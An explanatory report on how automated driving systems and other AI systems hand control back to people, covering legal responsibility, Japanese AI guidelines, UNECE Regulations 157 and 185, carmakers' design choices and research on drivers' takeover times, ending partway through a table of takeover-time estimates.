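# Responsibility when an AI system hands control back to a person, and how users should be told when it will

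## What happens when a machine hands control to a person

Some automated systems run a machine or carry out a task by themselves only while certain conditions hold, and signal a person to take over when those conditions end. Cars that drive themselves on motorways are the best-known example. Aircraft autopilots, remotely supervised vehicles and software agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) pass control back in similar ways. This handover runs from the first warning until the person has stable control. In a car it usually lasts seconds, and both the system and the person affect what happens during that time. After an accident, it can therefore be hard to tell who should have acted, who should pay and whether anyone has committed an offence.

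### A handover on the motorway

In an invented example, a woman is travelling at 108 km/h (30 metres a second) in a car that is steering, braking and accelerating by itself. She is reading a message on the centre screen, which is legal where she lives. The manufacturer designed the system for motorways with visible lane markings, in fair weather and below a set speed. These limits are its operational design domain. About 450 metres ahead, roadworks have covered the markings. The loss of markings is one of the system's switching conditions, the circumstances in which it will stop operating and prompt a person to take over.

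At second 0 a chime sounds, a red symbol of two hands on a wheel lights up and the message vanishes from the screen. This signal is the takeover request, which UK law and UN vehicle rules call a transition demand. The car will reach the roadworks in 15 seconds, which is the time budget. The manufacturer allows the woman ten of those seconds, called the transition period, to take control.

She looks up after one second. By second 3 she has seen the roadworks and put her hands on the wheel, and by second 5 she has checked her mirror. At second 6 she brakes, and the system disengages. Her takeover time, from the request to her first deliberate control input, is six seconds, during which the car has covered 180 metres. The handover is not over yet. She brakes harder than she needs to, drifts towards the edge of the lane and corrects, and she is not driving steadily until second 9.

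If she had not responded, the transition period would have ended at second 10, with 150 metres left. The system would then have begun a minimal risk manoeuvre, which is whatever it does to reach a safer state when nobody takes over, usually stopping. Braking at 3 metres per second squared would stop the car in exactly 150 metres. A longer transition period would leave less distance for braking. If the manufacturer had allowed her twelve seconds instead of ten, only 90 metres would have remained, and the car would have had to brake at 5 metres per second squared, a hard stop in front of following traffic.

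### Who must watch the road

The woman could read because of the kind of automation she was using. SAE International, an engineering standards body, numbers driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. In assisted driving (Level 2), the system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. Such a system might switch off when the markings ended on the same stretch of motorway. Its driver would get no transition period, because she should already have been watching the road.

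In conditional automation (Level 3), the system does all the driving under set conditions. The person, called the fallback user, may look away but must respond to a takeover request. UK law has a related term, user-in-charge, for a person who is in a position to control a self-driving vehicle but is not controlling it. At Levels 4 and 5, nobody has to watch, and safety does not depend on anyone taking over. At Level 4 this holds only inside the system's operational design domain. SAE uses "full" automation only for Level 5, where the system can drive wherever a person could.

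Assisted driving and conditional automation can look much the same from the driver's seat, because the wheel turns by itself in both. One car may offer both, so after a handover the driver may have to supervise a system that is still steering. A driver who mistakes assisted driving for conditional automation may look away when nobody else is watching the road.

### Who must act, who pays and who can be punished

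Responsibility here covers three separate questions: who must act now (operational responsibility), who pays for harm (civil liability), and who can be punished (criminal liability). A machine can be responsible for steering, but it cannot pay damages or serve a sentence, so civil and criminal liability must fall on a person or a company.

Suppose a van pulls in front of the car at second 4 and the car hits it. The system is still supposed to be driving while the woman gets ready to take over. The van's owner will probably seek payment from the car's insurer or manufacturer. A prosecutor may find nobody to charge, since the woman was doing what the system permitted and a product defect does not by itself make the manufacturer guilty of a driving offence.

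If the crash instead happens at second 8, the woman has the wheel and must act, and she could be charged with careless driving. But she has had the wheel for only two seconds, and if the request to take over came too late, a court may make the manufacturer pay part of the cost.

Now suppose that she never responds, and at second 12 a lorry runs into the back of the car as it brakes in a live lane. The system is acting at that moment. The manufacturer may have to pay, because it chose a stop in the lane as the safer state. A prosecutor may be able to charge the woman for ignoring the request, even though she touched nothing. The answers to who acted, who pays and who can be charged vary from country to country, and several legislatures have fixed some of them in advance by statute.

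Where no special statute applies, ordinary civil law does. In the *AI Working Group Report* (2020) of the Study Group on Consumers' Response to Digitalization, a panel under Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency considered a product with AI that damages household goods. The owner may be able to claim from the seller or manufacturer under the Product Liability Act, which asks whether the product had the safety it should normally have, or under the Civil Code for breach of contract or tort. The panel pointed out that these remedies apply only after the damage is done. To prevent harm, it wrote, consumers need to learn from the manual how much monitoring the product requires and under what conditions it operates. The panel did not consider a product that hands control to a person within a few seconds.

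### Japan's 2019 guidelines

*ＡＩ利活用ガイドライン* (AI Utilization Guidelines, 2019) had dealt with that situation a year earlier. It comes from another Japanese body, ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 (the Conference toward AI Network Society), which works under the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. One passage covers AI that operates through actuators (motors, brakes and other devices that turn a signal into movement) and that a person is meant to take over from once certain conditions arise.

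The Conference wrote that in such cases it needs to be clear in advance who is responsible before, during and after the switch. It expects AI service providers to explain to end users beforehand under what conditions control will switch and how to switch it, and to take other precautions, such as any necessary training, so that no problems arise once a person is operating the machine. It merely advises consumer users to know in advance who is responsible at each stage, to get the provider's explanation, and to acquire the ability and knowledge they need.

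The wording weakens from "needs" to "expected" to "desirable". The strongest term, "needs", applies to settling responsibility in advance, but the Conference did not say who must settle it. It could mean a provider, a business customer or a legislature.

In an annex, the Conference lists factors for deciding whether a person should be involved in an AI system's decisions at all, including the time available for human judgement and the ability one can expect of the user. It offers these factors for AI decisions in general, but they fit handovers well, because a person who has three seconds to respond, or who has never taken over from an automated system before, is a weak safeguard.

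The end users who should get the explanation and the training include both business users and consumer users. A business user uses AI in the course of business, and the Conference counts public agencies and non-profit professionals in this group. A consumer user uses it for any other purpose and, as the Study Group on Consumers’ Response to Digitalization notes, may be an individual or a corporation. The distinction depends on the purpose of the use, not on skill. For example, a haulage firm running lorries with conditional automation is a business user, while a family using the same system on a holiday drive are consumer users. The Conference says that a consumer user who operates and maintains an AI system personally may have to take as much care as a provider. It also says that a business user who merely uses a system may be unable to take full precautions, but should promptly ask the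 developer or provider to act.

The guidelines are not legally binding. The Conference describes them as soft law, meaning points that it expects users of AI (including service providers) to act on voluntarily, and did not intend them to be applied literally like a statute. Businesses also decide for themselves which of the ten principles matter to their use. A provider who skips the training therefore breaches no legal duty under the guidelines. A court deciding what safety a product should normally have might still treat them as a sign of what careful providers do, but this effect has not been established.

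### What survives in the 2026 guidelines

*AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), issued by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, has replaced the 2019 text. The current version, 1.2, is dated 31 March 2026. The first version, published in April 2024, merged the 2019 guidelines with two other sets, and the ministries intended businesses to use it instead of the older texts. The new guidelines are also non-binding.

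The main part does not include the handover passage or divide responsibility into stages. Its guidance is more general. The ministries ask businesses to make clear who takes which responsibilities, through contracts or voluntary commitments, and they count non-business users among the parties. They ask providers to inform people about proper and improper use, foreseeable risks and the causes of faults. The main part also calls for educating stakeholders "as necessary".

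The part of the passage about users remains in the appendix, a separate Japanese document from the communications ministry (総務省), *AI事業者ガイドライン 別添（付属資料）* (2026). Its chapter for business users repeats that users should know in advance where responsibility lies before, during and after the switch, receive the provider's explanation of the conditions and method for switching, and acquire the necessary ability and knowledge. The ministry applies this to both business and non-business users, and for consumers the wording has changed from "desirable" to the stronger "expected".

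The chapter for providers has no matching sentence. It covers telling users the proper scope of use and helping people learn to judge an AI system's output when the final decision is theirs. It does not mention allocating responsibility across a handover, explaining the switching conditions or training people to take over. The ministry therefore expects users to receive an explanation, but its chapter for providers does not specifically ask anyone to give it.

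The ministry lists a manufacturer's self-driving car among its example systems and classes the driver as a non-business user. Yet in the main part of the document, the two ministries exclude non-business users from their intended audience. The document therefore sets expectations for the woman on the motorway even though it was written for businesses.

The surviving passage may cover more than its wording suggests. In the appendix, the ministry uses "actuator" for devices that output images, sound, text or inferences as well as for motors and engines, so by that definition the passage also covers software. The ministry also gives the example of an airline's AI agent that finds and books flights. If such an agent had to stop halfway and hand the booking back to the traveller, the same expectations would apply.

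### Allocate, explain, train

The superseded, non-binding 2019 text therefore gives the clearest account of what providers should do. In it, the Conference explicitly expects providers to give explanations and training. It did not specify who should allocate responsibility, but providers cannot avoid sharing that task because they design the handover.

Allocating responsibility means establishing, for each stage of a handover, who must act, who would pay for any harm and who could be punished. A provider is mostly free to decide who must act, which it does by choosing the switching conditions, the transition period and the moment the system stops controlling the task. It can use contracts and insurance to settle who bears some of the cost, as far as the law allows. It cannot decide who is criminally liable, so it can only find out what the law is and tell the user.

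Explaining means telling the user beforehand what will end automated operation, how the request to take over looks and sounds, and what the machine will do if nobody responds. A driver told only that the system "works on motorways" does not know that roadworks will stop it. Users also need to understand the wording. When the Study Group's panel surveyed Japanese consumers about AI, many asked for plain explanations, and some complained of difficult katakana, the script used for most foreign technical terms in Japanese.

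Training goes further than information, because a person can understand a takeover request and still respond to it badly. The Conference adds that where an AI system could injure people, providers may also need to check in advance that the user is reliable. A haulage firm can train its own drivers, and the ministries expect every business to educate the staff who work with AI. A private motorist has no employer to train her, so if the provider doesn't do it, her first takeover may well be in real traffic at full speed.

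## Choosing the conditions for handing back control

Before a provider can explain a handover or train anyone for it, its engineers have to decide when the system will issue a takeover request, how long it will wait and what it will do if nobody responds. For cars, they make these decisions within published rules. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers automated lane keeping systems, a form of conditional automation for motorways. UNECE's vehicle forum writes technical rules that countries in and outside Europe apply when they approve new models. The current rules allow speeds of up to 130 km/h, while the original version, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), allowed only up to 60 km/h. The system may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic.

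Within those limits, the manufacturer chooses which situations will lead to a takeover request, and it must declare them when it applies for approval. The regulation leaves most of the switching conditions to the manufacturer but is much stricter about what must happen once one of them arises.

### What triggers a takeover request

| Trigger | Examples | When the system must issue the request |
|---|---|---|
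| Planned event | The exit where the driver's route leaves the motorway | Early enough for the car to stop before the event if nobody takes over |
| Unplanned event | Roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, an approaching emergency vehicle, a load falling from a lorry | As soon as it detects the event |
| System fault | A failed sensor | As soon as it detects the fault |
| Driver not available | An empty seat, an unbuckled belt, no sign that the driver is awake | After one second for an empty seat, on unbuckling for the belt, and after at most 15 seconds of unanswered warning for a driver who seems unresponsive |

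The rule for planned events sets a minimum distance between the request and the event. A car travelling at speed *v* that waits *T* seconds for the driver and then brakes at a steady rate *a* covers *vT* + *v*²/2*a* before it stops. UNECE requires a wait of at least ten seconds and limits braking to about 4 metres per second squared. At 130 km/h the car covers 361 metres while it waits and another 163 while it brakes, so the request has to come at least 524 metres before the exit. At 60 km/h about 200 metres is enough.

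For unplanned events no such guarantee is possible, because the system cannot warn of something it has not yet detected. The original regulation required sensors that could detect objects at least 46 metres ahead. A car doing 60 km/h covers that distance in 2.8 seconds, which gives a driver who is reading little time to respond, but the car can stop within it by braking at about 3 metres per second squared. The regulation relies on this ability. It requires the system to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed at which it operates, and to keep dealing with whatever happens while it waits for the driver. If a fallen load is close, the car therefore has to avoid it by itself, and the driver takes over afterwards.

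The covered lane markings in the motorway example were an unplanned event that the car happened to detect early. It might have had far less warning of a fog bank.

After an ordinary fault, such as the loss of a single sensor, the car asks the driver to take over and waits the usual time. It can start its minimal risk manoeuvre at once if the fault is severe, such as a power or brake failure, because it may not be able to drive safely for another ten seconds. The manufacturer must declare in advance which faults it treats as severe.

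The driver can trigger a takeover request by pressing the accelerator or brake firmly enough, or by switching on the indicator. The car must also issue a request when a condition for turning the system on is no longer met. For instance, if the system's data recorder stops working during a journey, the car must issue a request even though it is still driving well.

### Checking that somebody can take over

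A takeover request is useless if the driver is asleep or has climbed into the back. The car must therefore monitor the driver the whole time and treat them as unavailable unless at least two separate signs have shown otherwise in the last 30 seconds. UNECE gives blinking, eye closure, deliberate movements of the head or body, and use of the driver's controls as examples. Once the car treats the driver as unavailable, it gives a distinctive warning, and if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request.

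Under these limits, a car may be slow to respond if the driver loses consciousness just after it has registered two signs that she is available. It may take 30 seconds to classify her as unavailable, another 15 to issue the request and at least ten more to begin stopping. At 130 km/h, it would travel about two kilometres in those 55 seconds. A manufacturer can shorten the delay, since the system may classify a driver as unavailable at any time, for example when a camera detects closed eyes. But a very sensitive monitor will also give false alarms when drivers are merely sitting still, and drivers who get one every few minutes may stop taking them seriously.

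The regulation sets a much lower standard for being available than for being attentive. A driver reading a message counts as available because she blinks and moves her head. She counts as attentive only when she turns her gaze or head to the road ahead or the mirrors. She has to be available while the system is driving, and the stricter test applies when she takes the wheel.

### The ten seconds

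When the request begins, the car must give the driver a visual signal together with a sound, a vibration or both. It must also immediately shut off any films, messages or games on its own screens. The rule does not cover a book or a handheld phone, and phones are the most popular distraction.

Within four seconds, the warning must become more insistent and include something the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat or a short jab of the brakes. It must stay at that level until the request ends. The car keeps driving throughout. It may slow down, but it must not normally stop unless something is in its way.

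The regulation's best-known number is ten seconds. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must wait at least that long after the request before starting the minimal risk manoeuvre, except in a severe failure. The regulation sets no maximum, so a manufacturer may choose a longer wait where there is room. The minimum does not guarantee that the road will stay clear for ten seconds.

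Carmakers and national delegates disagreed about the figure from early on. In November 2015 a UN working group on automated steering met in Tokyo. Its agenda included *Toyota Motor survey on the transition time from ACSF to Manual Driving* (2015) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues and summarises papers on vehicle rules. (ACSF stands for automatically commanded steering function.) According to GlobalAutoRegs' notes on the discussion, the carmakers' international association, OICA, said four seconds should be sufficient, while Sweden had concerns about the numbers and the Dutch delegate thought they might be too low. The regulation eventually set ten seconds, more than twice OICA's figure. Whether ten seconds is enough depends on how people perform, which experiments can measure.

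### What counts as taking over

A car cannot simply switch itself off when the driver touches something, since a knee against the wheel would then end automated driving at 130 km/h. UNECE allows a driver to take over in several ways:

- by switching the system off with its own control, which must resist accidental presses, while in control of the steering;
- by steering with enough force, for long enough, while holding the wheel;
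- by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel;
- during a takeover request, by taking hold of the wheel while paying attention to the road.

If a driver brakes hard with both hands off the wheel, the car slows, but she has not taken over. The system keeps steering and issues a takeover request.

In the motorway example, the system disengaged when the woman braked at second 6. Under the last item on the list, Regulation 157 would also allow a design that disengaged at second 3, as soon as the car had confirmed her grip and her gaze. If a van then pulled in front at second 4, she would already be driving the car, although she had not yet done anything to control it. The manufacturer's choice between these designs moves the end of automated driving by three seconds, and the driver may not know which one she has bought.

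If the car is already braking hard to avoid a collision, it may delay handing back control until the danger has passed, and it can reduce or ignore driver input that has itself created the risk of a crash. This protects people who suddenly notice danger and wrench the wheel, but it also means a driver can be holding the wheel and trying to steer without being in control.

### If nobody responds

The minimal risk manoeuvre must bring the car to a standstill unless the driver takes over first. The hazard lights come on at the start. The car should brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, except in very short jolts meant to rouse the driver or during a severe failure. The woman's car would have stayed within that limit with its ten-second transition period, but not with a twelve-second one.

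The car has to choose the stopping place that reduces risk most in the circumstances. That may be the hard shoulder, the slowest lane or, if nothing better is within reach, the lane it is already in. A system that works above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, though it should normally wait three seconds before starting to do so. In an ordinary lane change, the car may not make an approaching vehicle brake harder than 3 metres per second squared. During the manoeuvre the limit rises to 3.7, and the gap the car leaves may be as short as half a second if it is moving towards a slower lane or the hard shoulder. UNECE has accepted some extra risk to the traffic behind to avoid leaving a car stationary in a fast lane.

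Once stopped, the car stays put until somebody drives it away, and the driver cannot use the system again without restarting the engine.

The compulsory stop in Regulation 157 goes further than SAE's general definition of conditional automation (Level 3). Under that definition, which Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* reproduces, the system disengages "an appropriate time after" its request, and the fallback user decides whether and how to reach a safer state. A system that left a sleeping driver in a moving car could therefore qualify as Level 3, but it could not get approval under Regulation 157.

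### Drive Pilot's list

Mercedes-Benz won the first approval under Regulation 157, in December 2021, for a system called Drive Pilot. Its list of conditions shows how much narrower a real product can be than the rules allow. For the American version, the company told customers that all of the following had to hold:

- the car is on an approved freeway with clear lane markings;
- traffic is moderate to heavy and moving at less than 40 mph (64 km/h);
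- it is daytime and the weather is clear;
- the camera above the driver's display can see the driver;
- there are no roadworks.

The German version had a limit of 60 km/h when it went on sale in 2022. Mercedes-Benz later raised the limit to 95 km/h when the car was in the right-hand lane and had another vehicle to follow.

Every item on the list is also a switching condition. The end of the approved freeway is a planned event, and in practice so is nightfall. Rain and roadworks are usually unplanned. A driver who slides down in her seat until the camera can't see her has become unavailable. The traffic condition is the strangest, because the system hands back control when traffic improves. When the jam clears and the cars ahead accelerate past 40 mph, the driver has to stop watching her film and drive. This handover is gentle because nothing is in the way, and if she is slow to respond, the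 car can continue at the system's maximum speed for a while.

The narrow list of conditions made the engineering easier. A low speed shortens the stopping distance, a vehicle ahead shows that the lane is passable, and daylight helps the cameras. But the list also meant that an owner who commuted on winter evenings might rarely be able to use the system she had paid for.

### The rules that UN members voted for in June 2026

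Regulation 157 covers only lane keeping on motorways. On 24 June 2026 the UNECE forum voted for two wider texts, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. They share a technical basis and cover conditional automation and all higher levels, in cars, lorries and buses, on any road the manufacturer designs the system for.

UN Regulations and Global Technical Regulations differ in legal force. UN Regulations bind the countries that apply them, including Japan, South Korea and the EU states, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Global Technical Regulations are templates for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides separately what to do with them. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, says in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each signatory is expected to start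 the process of adopting some or all of the text into national law, and that a country that finds it cannot do so explains why in writing.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported after the vote that the rules would take effect in roughly a month, but the formal treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, still lists the text as a draft. It would be adopted and enter into force the same day unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. Until it does, Regulation 157 remains the UN's binding rule on handovers from conditional automation.

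The new texts instead require a manufacturer to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is free of unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent and careful person. The law firm Sidley Austin noted in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* that the draft global regulation set no objective, quantitative performance requirements. At least one number from Regulation 157 has a counterpart, since an amendment proposed in May, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), put the deceleration for a fallback stop at 4 metres per second squared in an annex. But a company relying on a safety case would mostly have to argue that its transition period was long enough, whereas Regulation 157 sets a minimum of ten seconds.

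This is sensible because the drafters wanted one text for all vehicles, and ten seconds may suit a car on a motorway but make no sense for a delivery van at 20 km/h or a loaded lorry on a mountain road. The objection is that nobody can tell in advance what will pass. In its comments to the regulator, the American carmakers' association supported the new rules but complained that the comparison with a careful human driver "lacks objective measurement criteria" (Alliance for Automotive Innovation, 2026). Consumer Reports (2026), which usually wants tougher rules than carmakers do, told the regulator that the comparison was insufficient by itself for much the same reason. It also feared that without independent checks, a safety case could become paperwork in which the manufacturer assesses itself.

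For handovers, the clearest sign of what the new texts leave open is the list of changes that some countries already want. In September and October 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, submitted a series of proposals, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. They would require the car to:

- suspend any activity on its own screens that is allowed only during automated driving;
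- give a stronger warning if the person is not responding as expected;
- reduce its control gradually as the person takes over, and increase it again if the car is becoming unsafe;
- stop in a safer place if there is too little time for a handover, or if the time runs out and the person is not properly engaged.

Regulation 157 already requires several of these in some form. A country that approved cars under the current version of Regulation 185 could therefore get wider coverage but, on some points, vaguer handover rules.

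The same group found that the text does not clearly define when a handover started by the system begins. It wants to clarify that an early notice ("motorway ends in two minutes, get ready") does not start the procedure. If an early notice counted as the request, a manufacturer could claim to have given two minutes' warning when the real alarm came five seconds before the motorway ended.

A new working group will meet in The Hague from 7 December 2026 to begin the next phase, and its proposals are due by January 2029. The official guidance on how to read the rules is also unfinished, but the forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

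China has gone ahead with its own mandatory standard. Reports give 2026 as its publication year and July 2027 as its start date. At a January 2026 meeting recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Chinese delegate described the standard as based on the draft global regulation, with additional and more detailed provisions. If those provisions cover handovers, China may be the first large market to add fixed requirements like those in Regulation 157 to the new approach, and foreign carmakers would have to design for them.

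### Handing back to assisted driving

A driver who takes over from a system approved under UNECE Regulation 157 has to steer and control speed immediately. The regulation forbids the car from switching automatically to a mode that continues to do either. The car may phase out its steering support, and emergency braking stays on.

In December 2025, Germany and the United Kingdom submitted a proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*, to let automated driving fall back to assisted driving under the new rules. The question is now on the list of work for the next phase.

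A car that kept steering while the woman on the motorway got used to the road might have kept her from drifting towards the edge of her lane. But she could easily mistake assisted driving for automated driving and look away again. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers assisted driving, leaves responsibility with the driver and recognises that people tend to supervise less as the assistance gets better. A driver who has just watched a film for twenty minutes is poorly prepared to supervise the car.

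Whether assisted driving is a good fallback depends on why the automated system is handing over. Assisted driving also needs lane markings and working sensors, so it is a weak fallback where roadworks have covered the lines or heavy rain has obscured a camera's view. It makes more sense when the road is fine and the automated system has only reached one of its own limits, as when a traffic jam clears and Drive Pilot reaches its top speed. A sensible rule would allow the change in cases like that, and only after the driver had taken a deliberate action to accept it. Switching to assisted driving automatically for every trigger would bring back the confusion that Regulation 157 was written to prevent.

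### Doing without the handover

The more radical option is to build a Level 4 system, which never relies on a handover. The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles therefore do not require the car to monitor whether a driver is available.

A car with no fallback user still meets the conditions that would otherwise trigger a handover, such as rain or the end of a road. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records a proposal to correct draft guidance that had suggested a lower standard for stopping in systems without a fallback user. Under the proposed correction, systems with and without a fallback user must aim to stop in a safe place, in line with traffic rules, once they leave their operational design domain. A car with no fallback user must therefore be able to handle the rain or find somewhere safe to stop until it passes.

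That is workable for a taxi company, which can keep its cars in one city and call them in before a storm. A private buyer is less likely to accept it, because she expects her car to take her to her sister's house in the hills. Conditional automation exists because a person can handle situations that the machine can't, but it requires somebody to be ready to do so. For private cars, the better compromise is probably a system that can always stop safely by itself, so that a takeover is a convenience and not a necessity. Regulation 157 requires much of this, although the last resort it allows may still be a stop in a live lane.

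### Carmakers draw back

Several manufacturers have decided that conditional automation is not worth pursuing for now. Audi announced a traffic-jam system for its A8 saloon in 2017 and dropped it in 2020 without ever activating it for customers, citing the lack of a legal framework for approval. Regulation 157, which provided such a framework, came into force in January 2021.

In February 2025, Stellantis, the owner of Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, presented a system for speeds of up to 60 km/h. That August, Reuters reported that the company had shelved it because of high costs, technical difficulties and doubts about whether customers wanted it. Stellantis said the technology was ready but demand was limited.

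Mercedes-Benz, the pioneer, followed in January 2026, when it left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class. The German business newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the reasons were weak demand and high production costs. The company turned to a more capable assisted driving system, which works on city streets as well as motorways but requires the driver to watch the road.

While other manufacturers are leaving the market, General Motors announced in October 2025 that it would offer eyes-off motorway driving from 2028, starting with an electric Cadillac. Those leaving gave commercial and legal reasons, and none announced that its customers had failed to take over in time. Still, the switching conditions help to explain the poor sales. If a system hands back control as soon as it rains, its manufacturer can more easily argue that it is safe, but few people will pay for it. To widen the conditions,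 the manufacturer needs better sensors and duplicate brakes and steering, and it takes on responsibility for the driving in harder situations. Assisted driving avoids most of that expense because the driver is supposed to be watching all the time.

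## How long people need to take over

Regulation 157 gives a driver at least ten seconds after a takeover request. In that time she has to notice the request, put down whatever she was doing, look at the road, understand what is happening there, act, and steady the car. These steps overlap, and a driver can easily brake or steer before she knows what is around her.

### From the chime to a steady car

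*A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* (Li, Xuan and Li, 2023) splits a takeover into three phases: reaction, control and recovery. Most experiments time only the reaction. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, counts takeover time up to the driver's first conscious input. Experimenters usually define this as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10%. Some measure only until the hands return to the wheel, but that movement is nearly a reflex and takes about as long in easy situations as in hard ones.

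Studies measure takeover time differently, so two studies can report different times for drivers who behaved in the same way. *Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) measured the time until the driver pressed a button on the steering wheel, which drivers can do before they have decided how to deal with the road ahead.

A take-over request can also draw a driver's eyes away from the road. In *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022) put 30 people in a car on public roads and led them to believe it was driving itself, a method known as Wizard of Oz. Participants looked at the road less than when driving manually, and their individual glances away from it lasted longer. When the request came, they looked away from the road and towards the instrument cluster, presumably to find out what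 they needed to do.

### Acting before understanding

An experiment in France shows what can happen when a driver acts in time but has missed part of the scene. Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, analysed 113 drivers aged 20 to 60 in a simulator. Each read a text on a side screen for about six minutes while the car followed another vehicle at 110 km/h. Two seconds after the text stopped, the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car eight seconds ahead. At the same moment, the system issued a takeover request.

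Two faster cars were coming up in the left-hand lane. The first was visible in the mirror when the request came, but three seconds later it was in the driver's blind spot. Anyone who checked the mirror after that could have thought the gap was free.

Fifty of the 113 drivers crashed, mostly into the first of the faster cars. Many had evidently reacted soon enough to leave the blocked lane but steered into a car they did not know was there. Of the 63 who avoided a collision, 41 stopped or slowed sharply and let both cars pass. Afterwards, all the drivers marked on a diagram which vehicles they had seen, and those who had avoided a collision did somewhat better. The 44% collision rate is a poor guide to ordinary motorways, because the researchers chose a scenario that had split drivers about evenly in an earlier study. Although eight seconds was plenty of time to start responding, many drivers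 needed longer to make a good decision.

The danger can also keep growing after the driver has taken control. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with assisted driving, most of them in North America. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle in front when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision (how long the two vehicles would take to meet if neither changed speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. In cases where the driver braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

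Part of this is expected, because people take over when a situation is getting worse, and brakes need time to work. But these drivers were supposed to be watching the road, and most of those who braked or steered had begun before the assistance disengaged. A driver who has just looked up from a film is less prepared to take over.

How long drivers need to deal with a hazard after taking control depends heavily on the hazard. In *When Context Dominates* (July 2026), Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues tested 38 drivers with an average age of 28 in a simulator. Each driver met two hazards, a pedestrian who walked into the road and a crashed or stopped vehicle in the left lane. They met each hazard three times, once with no other task, once during a conversation and once during a spoken memory test. The researchers timed each driver from the first control input, which is where takeover time ends,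 until the driver had stopped, changed lanes or passed the hazard.

When drivers had no other task, that interval averaged about 15 seconds for the pedestrian and 8.6 for the vehicle. Neither the conversation nor the memory test changed it measurably. Drivers also braked harder for the pedestrian and varied their speed more, probably because they could not tell what he would do next. The comparison is imperfect because the pedestrian consistently came earlier in the session, so drivers had more practice by the time they met the vehicle, and because the two scenes differed in urgency and visibility as well as movement.

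The drivers with nothing else to do rated the drive as more mentally demanding than those doing the memory test did. Azimi and colleagues suggest that waiting for something to go wrong is tiring in itself, or that drivers neglected the memory test to watch the road. Both tasks left the drivers' eyes free, so the result doesn't support letting drivers read.

### From two seconds to twenty-five

Early experiments suggested that drivers could take over quickly. In 2013 Gold and colleagues gave drivers 5 or 7 seconds' warning at 120 km/h, and the drivers responded after an average of 2.1 and 2.9 seconds respectively. Seven seconds became a standard warning time in later experiments, although Gold's team had noted that drivers were poorly aware of their surroundings even with that much warning.

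*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies. Their mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. People responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and when they heard or felt the request instead of only seeing it. They responded more slowly when they were using a handheld device or doing a task that occupied their eyes.

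In 2017, Eriksson and Stanton studied takeovers with no emergency. Their drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 98 metres in 2.72 seconds, 361 metres in 10 seconds and 928 metres in 25.7 seconds.

The slowest of those drivers may have been capable of responding sooner, since they had no need to hurry. People use some of the extra time they get. When Wu and colleagues tested warnings of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds in 2024, mean takeover times were 2.1, 3.0, 3.5 and 3.1 seconds. A very short takeover time can therefore be a sign of panic. An average from urgent experiments shows how fast people can respond when they must, and manufacturers should not use it to decide how much time to give drivers. The carmakers' association once thought four seconds sufficient, but with an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, that would leave the typical driver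 little more than a second to do anything useful.

Researchers' recommendations vary widely, and a review by Liang and colleagues lists suggested time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. They vary partly because teams differed on what counted as a good takeover. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes one experiment in which drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds' warning but most safely with 7, and another in which they understood the situation best with 16 to 30. The experiment in *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, published in August 2026, used 5 seconds because earlier work had found that this was enough time to start a response.

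### The slow drivers behind an average

Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, pointed out that the meta-analysis combined the mean of each group, so individual drivers could have taken much longer than the pooled figures. These slower drivers matter most for safety. The meta-analysis also measured how quickly drivers took over, but not how well.

Most takeover times cluster at the fast end, with a long tail of slow responses. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has this shape. If *m* is the median and *s* is the standard deviation of the logarithm, the share of drivers who need longer than *t* seconds is 1 − Φ(ln(*t*/*m*)/*s*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first row below uses illustrative round numbers. The other two use the means and standard deviations that Li and colleagues reported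 in 2018 for drivers who were reading when they received a non-urgent request to take over.

| Drivers | Median (seconds) | *s* | Need more than 7 seconds | Need more than 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 3.0 | 0.60 | 8% | 2% |
| Younger, reading | 3.2 | 0.47 | 5% | 0.8% |
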